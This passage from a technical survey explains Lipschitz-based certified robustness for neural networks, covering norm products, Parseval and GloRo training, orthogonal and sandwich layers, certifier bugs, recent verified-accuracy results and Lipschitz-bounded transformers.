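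Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, set out the argument from large norms to fragility as a chain. Large layer norms would have to imply a large global constant, which would have to imply large local constants near the data, which would have to make predictions change. They show that the chain can break in two places. Layers with arbitrarily large norms can form a network whose Lipschitz constant is 0, as in the earlier dead-neuron example. And a network can have a huge global constant but be flat around all the data. Consider

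$$f(x)=\max(0,1000x+1)-\max(0,1000x-1)-1,$$

where the sign of $f$ is the predicted label. The function rises from −1 to 1 between $x=-0.001$ and $x=0.001$ and is flat elsewhere. If one class lies below −1 and the other above 1, no change smaller than 1 can alter a prediction. The true Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so even an exact global constant certifies a radius of only 0.001. The product is 2,000, which halves that radius. Liang and Huang prove a general version: if examples of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some network classifies everything correctly under any perturbation up to $\varepsilon$ and has a Lipschitz constant as large as one likes.

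They also measured layer norms in convolutional networks from three kinds of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, although the adversarially trained networks were more robust. By contrast, Fazlyab and colleagues found that robust training lowered the SDP bound of MNIST networks with one hidden layer. Both findings can hold because the SDP bound accounts for how the layers interact, while individual layer norms do not. The two studies' networks also differed greatly in size and type.

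### Lowering the product during training

Researchers began limiting layer norms during training in the hope of making networks more robust. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the rows of each hidden weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. After every training step, the algorithm makes a small correction,

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W ,$$

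which changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma+\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$. Values below 1 grow and values slightly above 1 shrink, so all of them gather around 1. Residual blocks take a weighted average of their inputs instead of a sum, which keeps their factor at 1 too.

Cisse and colleagues tested the networks with a single-step gradient attack. When the perturbation was 1% as long as the image, the method raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.6% to 55.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 92.7% to 93.6% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. But on CIFAR-100, combining the method with adversarial training lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 39.6% under the strongest attack.

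Tsuzuku and colleagues later trained the same kind of residual network on SVHN and used a stronger attack with 100 optimization steps. The table gives the accuracy for different perturbation sizes.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
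| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Neither the Parseval constraint nor the spectral norm penalty clearly improved on weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that batch normalization can cancel such constraints by scaling the channels back up, so limiting only the weight matrices may not reduce the complete product. Even if the complete product falls, the margin may fall too, and robustness depends on both. Liang and Huang found that three ways of reducing layer norms improved generalization but slightly hurt robustness. So on an otherwise unmodified network, a smaller product of weight norms is not good evidence of greater robustness.

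Lipschitz-margin training includes batch normalization in the product and trains the margin at the same time. At each training step, it adds $\sqrt2\,c$ times the current product to every score except the correct class's, where $c$ is a chosen target radius, and then computes the usual loss. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original margin exceeds the added amount, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius of $c$. The norms come from one round of power iteration per step, starting from the previous step's vector, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. If $c$ is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every input the same scores.

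On the small convolutional MNIST network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012, which covers changing nine pixels by one brightness level each, to 1.02, which covers turning any single pixel from black to white. The estimated slack factor fell from 39.9 to 1.42, and the smallest perturbation found was typically only 1.72 times the certified radius. The SVHN network reached a median radius of only 0.029. A more ambitious target and a small change to the architecture raised it to over 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%.

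Engineers still use the product to compute robustness certificates. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, penalized the product while training a network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. The product fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. In a test with real radios, the worst error was 0.082 and the certified limit was 0.128.

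### Bounds that are too small

A Lipschitz bound that is too large makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still valid. If the bound is too small, the certified radius may contain adversarial examples.

Power iteration is an obvious source of such errors. In the earlier test by Delattre and colleagues, it underestimated the norm by an average of 3.3% after ten rounds. The same error in each of ten layers would make the product 28% too low and the radius 40% too large. In an ordinary network with a slack factor of 40, the certificates would still be true because the slack more than covers the error. With a slack factor of 1.42, the error would use up almost all the slack. Accurate norms therefore matter most in networks where the product is a good bound.

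Tsuzuku and colleagues give a correction that turns power iteration into a probable upper bound. Let $R_k$ be the estimate of $\|W\|^2$ after $k$ rounds, $n$ the number of inputs to the layer, and $\Delta_k=n(R_k-R_{k-1})$. Then

$$\|W\|^2\le R_k+\tfrac12\Big(\Delta_k+\sqrt{\Delta_k(4R_k+\Delta_k)}\Big)$$

holds with a probability of at least about 20% for one random starting vector. With 128 starting vectors and the largest resulting bound, the chance of failure is below $10^{-12}$. The factor $n$ makes the correction demanding, however. For a convolution with 200,704 inputs, a correction of 1% requires successive estimates to agree to about five parts in ten billion, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can resolve.

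Reshaping a convolution's kernel into a small matrix also gives a norm that is too low. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the true norm lies between the reshaped matrix's norm and $\sqrt n$ times that norm, where $n$ is now the largest number of output positions that one input position affects. For a three-by-three kernel that moves one pixel at a time, $\sqrt n$ is 3. The earlier kernel of ones reaches the upper limit, so ten such layers could make the product too small by a factor of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Multiplying each reshaped norm by $\sqrt n$ makes the bound valid again but often loose. Cisse and colleagues included this factor in Parseval networks.

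Programming errors can be just as damaging. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the software that accompanied Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, a later method for training certifiable networks:

- **Normalization.** To avoid dividing by zero during power iteration, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length before each rescaling, which made the estimated norm too low for layers with very small weights.
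- **Tied scores.** When comparing the top score with its rivals, the code left out every class that shared the top score, instead of only the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, it certified the prediction at any radius, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** For weights close to the smallest number that single precision normally represents, about $10^{-38}$, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certified everything.

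Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the normalization error on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The software then reported a verified robust accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and certified) of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set. Somebody could use this trick to publish a fragile network that appears robust. An attacker who knows the weights can exploit the tie error by searching for an input that makes all the scores zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on three image datasets.

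### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies a prediction at some radius, no input within that radius receives a different label. The program uses the score-difference formula and computes the hidden layers' norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. It calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers.

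Exact fractions would become enormous under repeated matrix multiplication, so the program rescales the matrix in every round and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. If truncation turns a matrix $G$ into $T$, then $\|G\|\le\|T\|+\|G-T\|$, so the program adds an upper bound on $\|G-T\|$ to keep the result from being too low. To bound $\sqrt a$ from above, it replaces an estimate $s$ by the average of $s$ and $a/s$. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, which here is $\sqrt a$, so every new estimate is an upper bound.

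The researchers tested the certifier on networks they had trained to have a small product of layer spectral norms, using the method of Leino and colleagues. Fashion MNIST is a dataset of small images of clothes.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Radius | Verified robust accuracy | Same, by the unverified code | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
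| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

Using a reliable bound therefore lowered the certified share of predictions by at most 0.22 percentage points on these networks. On MNIST, the program certified a share only 1.72 points below the share that survived several attacks, so its result was close to the best possible. The long calculation runs once per network, and certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, although Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add.

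The proof also assumes that the network itself computes exactly, but a real network rounds at every layer. If the margin barely exceeds the required amount, rounding could change the label of an input inside the certified radius. Ruling this out requires a proven bound on the rounding error in the scores, which the certifier could then subtract from the margin.

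## Networks trained to make the product bound nearly exact

Many sets of weights compute nearly the same function, and their products of spectral norms can differ by orders of magnitude. An ordinary loss has nearly the same value for all of them, so training can end at weights with a very large product. If the loss also depends on the product, gradient descent moves towards weights with a small product. Lipschitz-margin training uses such a loss, and it brought a small MNIST network's estimated slack factor close to 1. Later methods achieve similar results on larger networks, some using layers that allow little slack from the start.

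### Alignment in linear networks

In a network without activation functions, ordinary gradient descent can remove the slack by itself. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_K\cdots W_1$. With very small steps, the weights follow

$$\dot W_k=-(W_K\cdots W_{k+1})^{\top}\,G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^{\top},$$

where the dot means the rate of change during training. It follows that $W_{k+1}^{\top}\dot W_{k+1}=\dot W_kW_k^{\top}$, and adding each side to its own transpose gives

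$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_{k+1}^{\top}W_{k+1}\big)=\frac{d}{dt}\big(W_kW_k^{\top}\big).$$

The difference between these two matrices therefore never changes. If it is zero, the right singular vectors of $W_{k+1}$ match the left singular vectors of $W_k$, the singular values match too, and the product bound is exact.

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2018 that the product bound becomes exact in the limit for deep linear networks with one output, trained with the logistic loss on two linearly separable classes. The weights keep growing under this loss, so the difference between WₖWₖᵀ and Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ for neighbouring layers, which gradient flow keeps fixed, becomes negligible by comparison. Each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix, and the leading singular vectors of neighbouring layers align.

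This argument fails with ReLU gates because only the diagonal entries of the identity still hold. For each neuron, the sum of squared incoming weights (including the bias) minus the sum of squared outgoing weights therefore stays constant. This limits how badly scaled a neuron can become, but it doesn't align the layers, and ordinary deep ReLU networks end up with large slack factors.

Minimizing the product directly can also remove the slack. Kuang and colleagues prove this for the earlier case of square matrices that multiply to the identity. For example, if $a\ge1$, $\mathrm{diag}(a,1)$ followed by $\mathrm{diag}(1/a,1)$ has a product bound of $a$, and lowering $a$ to 1 removes the slack without changing the function. Any square matrix $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ can likewise be factored without slack by giving each of $K$ layers a factor $\Sigma^{1/K}$, so that the layers' spectral norms multiply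 to that of $M$.

Kuang and colleagues infer that penalizing the product should also tighten the bound in nonlinear networks with more weights than they need. This is plausible but unproven, and choosing the weights well can't always make the bound exact. The function $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but the smallest possible product for a network that computes it with one hidden ReLU layer is 2, as network B showed.

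### A class for inputs the network cannot certify

Leino and colleagues put the robustness certificate into the classifier's output. Their GloRo networks (short for "globally robust") have one extra class, which means that the network can't certify its prediction. Let $j$ be the class with the highest ordinary score, and let $K_{ij}$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f_j-f_i$, calculated from the layers' spectral norms. For a target radius $\varepsilon$, the extra class has the score

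$$f_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\,\big(f_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ij}\big).$$

If $f_j$ is still the highest score, no input change smaller than $\varepsilon$ can alter the prediction. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and every $K_{ij}$ is 4. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the extra score is $3+0.3\times4=4.2$, which is below 5, so the network certifies its prediction. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the extra score is $3+0.6\times4=5.4$, which is above 5, so the network abstains.

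The extra class is never the correct label for a training example, so the usual classification loss penalizes the network whenever it abstains. Training can lower this loss by increasing the margin or reducing the spectral norms. Lipschitz-margin training has a similar goal, but it adds a penalty to the scores of all the incorrect classes, including those that score far below the correct one. GloRo adds only one score, which depends on the competing class closest to overtaking the predicted one.

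Leino and colleagues also prove that relying on a global constant need not reduce certified accuracy. If local constants certify a classifier's predictions at radius $\varepsilon$ on a finite set of points, any two of those points with different predictions must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would need two different labels. A second classifier can then give every input the label of the nearest point in the set. Its score is the distance to the resulting decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. This score has a global Lipschitz constant of 1 and exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value at every point in the set, so the global constant certifies all of them at the same radius.

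The theorem concerns the true global constant, and a network that computes this function may have a much larger product bound. The construction is also a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can label new images poorly. So the theorem rules out one objection to global bounds, but it doesn't show that training will find a network that generalizes well and has a small product.

Leino and colleagues got more encouraging measurements when they compared the product bound for GloRo networks with the steepest slope they could find by optimization. They also searched for the steepest slope near each test image and averaged the results.

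| Dataset | Product-based bound | Largest global value found | Ratio | Average local value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The search may have missed steeper points, so the true slack factors are at most these ratios. The CIFAR-10 network has eight weight layers, so a ratio of 1.4 is a factor of about 1.05 per layer, compared with 2 to 3 in Scaman and Virmaux's ordinary ten-layer networks.

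The remaining slack still lowered verified robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, replacing the upper bound with the largest value found would raise that accuracy from 58% to 64% at a radius of 36/255 (0.141). The resulting certificates would not be valid, but the increase shows roughly how much a perfect global bound could add.

At the same radius, the best earlier method, BCP, reached 51.3%, although it used local bounds in both training and certification. GloRo certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, and BCP took 5.8 seconds. Training for a small global bound was therefore more effective here than computing a tighter bound for each image.

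### Preserving the length of gradients

Another approach fixes the product at 1 and trains the network within that limit. If the bound is loose, the network can't become as steep as the limit allows. For example, dividing each matrix in network A by its spectral norm gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,1)$. The product bound is 1 at any depth, but each pair of layers multiplies positive inputs by 0.1. After ten layers the true constant is 0.00001, so the scores hardly respond to the input and the margins are tiny.

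Orthogonal weight matrices avoid the looseness caused by misalignment between layers. All their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector, and there is no most-stretched direction for the next layer to be misaligned with.

The activation must preserve length as well. MaxMin, which Anil and colleagues proposed, does so because its Jacobian only reorders coordinates, whereas a ReLU can zero out part of a gradient. MaxMin also makes the product bound exact for a version of network B whose input and output weights are both $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values become $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$ after MaxMin, and the output is $|x|$. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, which equals the product of the two layers' norms, and the bound stays exact for a chain of 20 copies. Leino and colleagues found that MaxMin worked substantially better than ReLU in GloRo networks.

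For a network with a single score and last-layer weights $w$, the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^{\top}P_1^{\top}\cdots W_{K-1}^{\top}P_{K-1}^{\top}w,$$

where the matrices $P_k$ reorder coordinates. If no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, every $W_k$ can have perpendicular rows of length 1. Each $W_k^{\top}$ then preserves length, so the gradient has length $\|w\|$ at almost every input, and the product bound is exact almost everywhere. A layer that widens the network can't have this property, because its transpose shortens some vectors.

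Even an exact bound may give a certified radius smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. The function $|x|+1$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at $x=0$, and it is positive for every input, yet the certified radius at $x=0$ is only 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that near the boundary, a smooth score whose gradient always has length 1 equals the distance to the boundary. A crease, such as the one at $x=0$ in this example, can make the two differ.

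Brau and colleagues divide the ways of keeping weights orthogonal into three groups:

- **Penalties.** Parseval networks penalize $\|W^{\top}W-I\|_F^2$. This brings each matrix only close to orthogonal, so the bound of 1 isn't guaranteed.
- **Parameterizations.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix $\theta$, and a formula converts it into an orthogonal one. If $A=\theta-\theta^{\top}$, then $A^{\top}=-A$ and $\exp(A)^{\top}\exp(A)=\exp(-A)\exp(A)=I$. The Cayley transform $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ is another such formula.
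- **Constrained optimizers.** The matrix starts out orthogonal, and every training step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line.

Applying the formula to convolutions takes more work. If images wrap around at the edges, one can apply it separately to the small matrix at each spatial frequency, but this requires Fourier transforms in every layer.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) take less computation. They divide column $i$ of a free matrix $\theta$ by the square root of $\sum_j|\theta^{\top}\theta|_{ij}$, which keeps the spectral norm at or below 1. If the columns are already perpendicular, this scales them to length 1. The formula alone allows a good deal of slack, but Wang and Manchester note that trained AOL layers end up almost orthogonal.

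### Treating a layer and its activation together

Some architectures bound a weight matrix and its activation as a single unit. The convex potential layer (CPL) is a residual block of the form

$$x\mapsto x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^{\top}\rho(Wx+b).$$

The layer's Jacobian is $I-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}W^{\top}DW$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of ReLU gates, each 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of $W^{\top}DW$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The usual rule for residual blocks adds the constants of the two branches, which gives $1+2=3$ per block and about 3.5 billion for 20 blocks, while the true constant is at most 1. With a single neuron and $W=-1$, the layer computes $x+2\max(0,-x)$, which is $|x|$.

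SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) generalize CPL by replacing $\|W\|^2$ with a separate number for each neuron. A simple formula chooses the numbers, so training doesn't need to solve a semidefinite program. Sandwich layers, by Wang and Manchester, place the activation between two matrices:

$$h\mapsto\sqrt2\,A^{\top}\Psi\,\rho\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh+b\big),\qquad AA^{\top}+BB^{\top}=I,$$

with $\Psi$ diagonal and positive. A version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ from unrestricted matrices, so ordinary gradient descent works.

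Wang and Manchester prove that networks built from sandwich layers are exactly those for which LipSDP can prove the chosen bound. Training can therefore search the whole set without solving an SDP. When such a network is written in ordinary form, the weight matrix between two activations combines $B$ from one sandwich layer with $A$ from the layer before it, so its spectral norm can exceed 1. This is why their earlier network could have a product of 65.9 and a guaranteed constant of 1. Sandwich layers thus provide a better bound than the plain product, rather than making the product itself a good bound as orthogonal layers do. As with LipSDP, the bound cannot take biases into account.

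### Training with the plain product

Kuang and colleagues returned to the plain product and changed the activation instead. Their quadrature activation replaces each coordinate $t$ by two numbers,

$$t\mapsto\big(\lambda\cos(t/\lambda),\ \lambda\sin(t/\lambda)\big),$$

where $\lambda>0$ is trainable. The derivatives are $-\sin(t/\lambda)$ and $\cos(t/\lambda)$, whose squares add up to 1. The activation therefore preserves the length of every small movement, and no neuron can die.

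This design also deals with biases. For $\lambda=1$, a shifted sine is a combination of the two outputs,

$$w\sin(t+b)=(w\sin b)\cos t+(w\cos b)\sin t,$$

so the weights can do the work of a bias. If two shifted sines cancel, their combined weights are zero, and the product bound is zero too. The trainable $\lambda$ provides the freedom that diagonal rescaling gives a ReLU network.

The training loss includes the product of the layer spectral norms multiplied by a coefficient $\mu$. The algorithm periodically multiplies $\mu$ by the current product divided by its target, which strengthens the penalty when the product is above the target and weakens it when the product is below.

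Kuang and colleagues compared this method with AOL, CPL, SLL and sandwich layers on MNIST, capping the Lipschitz bound at ten different values from 10 to 100. CPL had the lowest training loss at the three smallest caps, and quadrature had the lowest at the other seven. The table shows selected results.

| Limit | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU, plain product | Quadrature, plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
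| 10 | 0.00044 | 0.00031 | 0.0033 | 0.00055 |
| 27.8 | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The ReLU column separates the effect of the training method from that of the activation. Penalizing the plain product of a ReLU network gave a loss about eleven times that of CPL at the strictest limit, but a lower loss than sandwich layers at the loosest limit, even though sandwich layers have a more accurate bound. So a suitable penalty can make the plain product competitive even with ReLUs, but the activation matters a lot under a strict limit.

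These differences had little effect on classification, with test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. The comparison measures loss rather than the slack in the bound, so it is only indirect evidence that the product had become tight.

Quadrature had a clearer advantage in a second experiment. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and limited the bound to 1 in a distance measure that the network learned. Quadrature's reconstruction error on the training images was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other 1-Lipschitz networks, including one with MaxMin, did about as well as the linear method or worse.

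### What a limit on the norms costs

Huster et al. and Anil et al. found that a strict limit on the product can prevent a ReLU network from representing even simple functions such as $|x|$. Sorting activations such as MaxMin avoid this problem. According to Leino et al., suitably constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function on a given region without exceeding that function's Lipschitz constant.

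*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reduce the drawback for ReLU networks. It starts with the tent function $\tfrac12-|x-\tfrac12|$ on $[0,1]$, which a network with two hidden neurons computes with the same slack as network B.

The two neurons receive exactly opposite inputs, so they are never active together. Shi and colleagues therefore define a split product, which is based only on groups of neurons that contain no such pair. Each layer's factor in the product is the largest spectral norm of any submatrix that connects one such group to another. The split product of the tent network is exactly 1, even when many copies are chained together.

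Deep networks usually approximate $x^2$ by repeatedly composing a sawtooth function, and each copy of the sawtooth multiplies the plain product by $6\sqrt2\approx8.5$. Ten copies multiply it by almost two billion, although the slope of $x^2$ never exceeds 2 on the interval. A rescaled construction by Shi and colleagues keeps the split product below 4 at any depth.

They extend this to functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$, roughly the number of derivatives, where $s>d/2+1$. A network with fixed width and a depth of about $D\ln D$ can approximate such a function with an error of order $D^{-s/d}$, while its split product stays below a fixed limit. They also show that regression with a penalty on the split product learns from data at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

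So a fixed limit on a suitable norm product doesn't by itself prevent accurate approximation. But the guarantee is far from practical image classification, since its condition requires more than 393 derivatives for MNIST. The limit can also be enormous. An explicit constant for some parts of the construction is about 138 with one input but exceeds $e^{10^{12}}$ with two. The split product equals the plain product in any network without exactly opposite neurons, which ordinary training from random weights will almost never produce.

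Leino later argued that piecewise linear networks face another limit, because the distance to a decision boundary is often a curved function. Suppose one class contains all points in the plane whose coordinates are both negative. The distance from $(1,1)$ to this region is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The function $\max(x,y)$ has the correct boundary and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its value at $(1,1)$ is 1, so the certified radius is 29% too small. Adding a third linear piece, $(x+y)/\sqrt2$, makes the certificate exact on the diagonal and at most 7.6% too small elsewhere.

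With $n$ inputs, the corresponding construction has $2^n-1$ pieces, one for every nonempty set of coordinates. A piecewise linear network may therefore need much more capacity to certify a boundary than to represent it, even if its Lipschitz bound is exact. Leino suggested smooth activations as a possible remedy.

### Verified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Verified accuracy has risen considerably since GloRo. BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) builds orthogonal layers from reflections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates orthogonal matrices directly during training, which made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights. The table gives the verified robust accuracies that *LipNeXt* reports for both methods.

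| Dataset | Radius | BRONet | LipNeXt | LipNeXt accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.141) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.282) | 67.4% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.424) | 54.5% | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.141) | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 22.4% | 41.0% |

Both CIFAR-10 networks trained on additional synthetic images. Without those images, LipNeXt's best result at a radius of 0.141 was 73.2%. On ImageNet, BRONet used synthetic images and LipNeXt did not, but LipNeXt had about 23 times as many weights. The two ImageNet rows for LipNeXt come from separately trained networks, and training for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

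These radii are small for large images. An ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, so a change with a Euclidean norm of 0.141, spread evenly, alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Even at a radius of 1, the change is about two thirds of a level. The certificates also cover larger changes to a few pixels, but they leave out many changes that a person would barely notice.

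In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of only some coordinates, so its slopes are always 1 or −1. These choices make the product bound nearly exact within the main blocks.

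How the norms are controlled seems to matter less. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier methods trained on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images, all with verified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at a radius of 0.141. One of them, which estimates the norms by power iteration and penalizes their product, reached 78.1%, within 0.2 percentage points of BRONet's orthogonal layers. Much of the later progress came from more data and larger networks. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at a radius of 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised verified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it.

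Rounding errors can still make such certificates false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) shows that someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images, even from a formally verified certifier, if that certifier assumes exact arithmetic. The paper also gives a check that accounts for rounding in the network itself. The check rejects all the false certificates found this way and lowers verified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measurements before deployment recover most of the loss.

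### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers need a different attention layer before these methods can give a global guarantee. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the same idea as CPL. Their layer subtracts a multiple of the attention output from the current token:

$$x\mapsto x-\eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{x^{\top}Ay_j}}{\sum_k e^{x^{\top}Ay_k}},$$

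where the $y_j$ are the other tokens, held fixed. The Jacobian with respect to $x$ is the identity minus $\eta$ times the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the weights $p_j$. No eigenvalue of that covariance exceeds the largest $\|Ay_j\|^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by this value, the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in $x$.

Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers of this type can approximate any function of a token and its context that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and Lipschitz in the context, as long as the tokens stay in a bounded region. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite but not limited to 1, and it depends on the region and the depth. The permitted $\eta$ shrinks as tokens get larger, so choosing it for each layer requires a bound on that layer's inputs.

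Keeping the bound small can reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse and colleagues (2025) enforced an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant throughout training. A transformer with two million weights and a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On internet text, a model with 145 million weights reached 21% with a bound below 10, and matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% required raising the bound to $10^{264}$.

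A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a robustness guarantee, but the transformer may be far less sensitive than that, because most of the bound could be slack, as in an ordinary ResNet50. Replacing the common optimizer AdamW with Muon, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm, gave equal performance with a lower bound. The constrained models also trained without layer normalization and other measures that usually keep training stable.

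Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits more useful for stabilizing transformer training than for certifying predictions.
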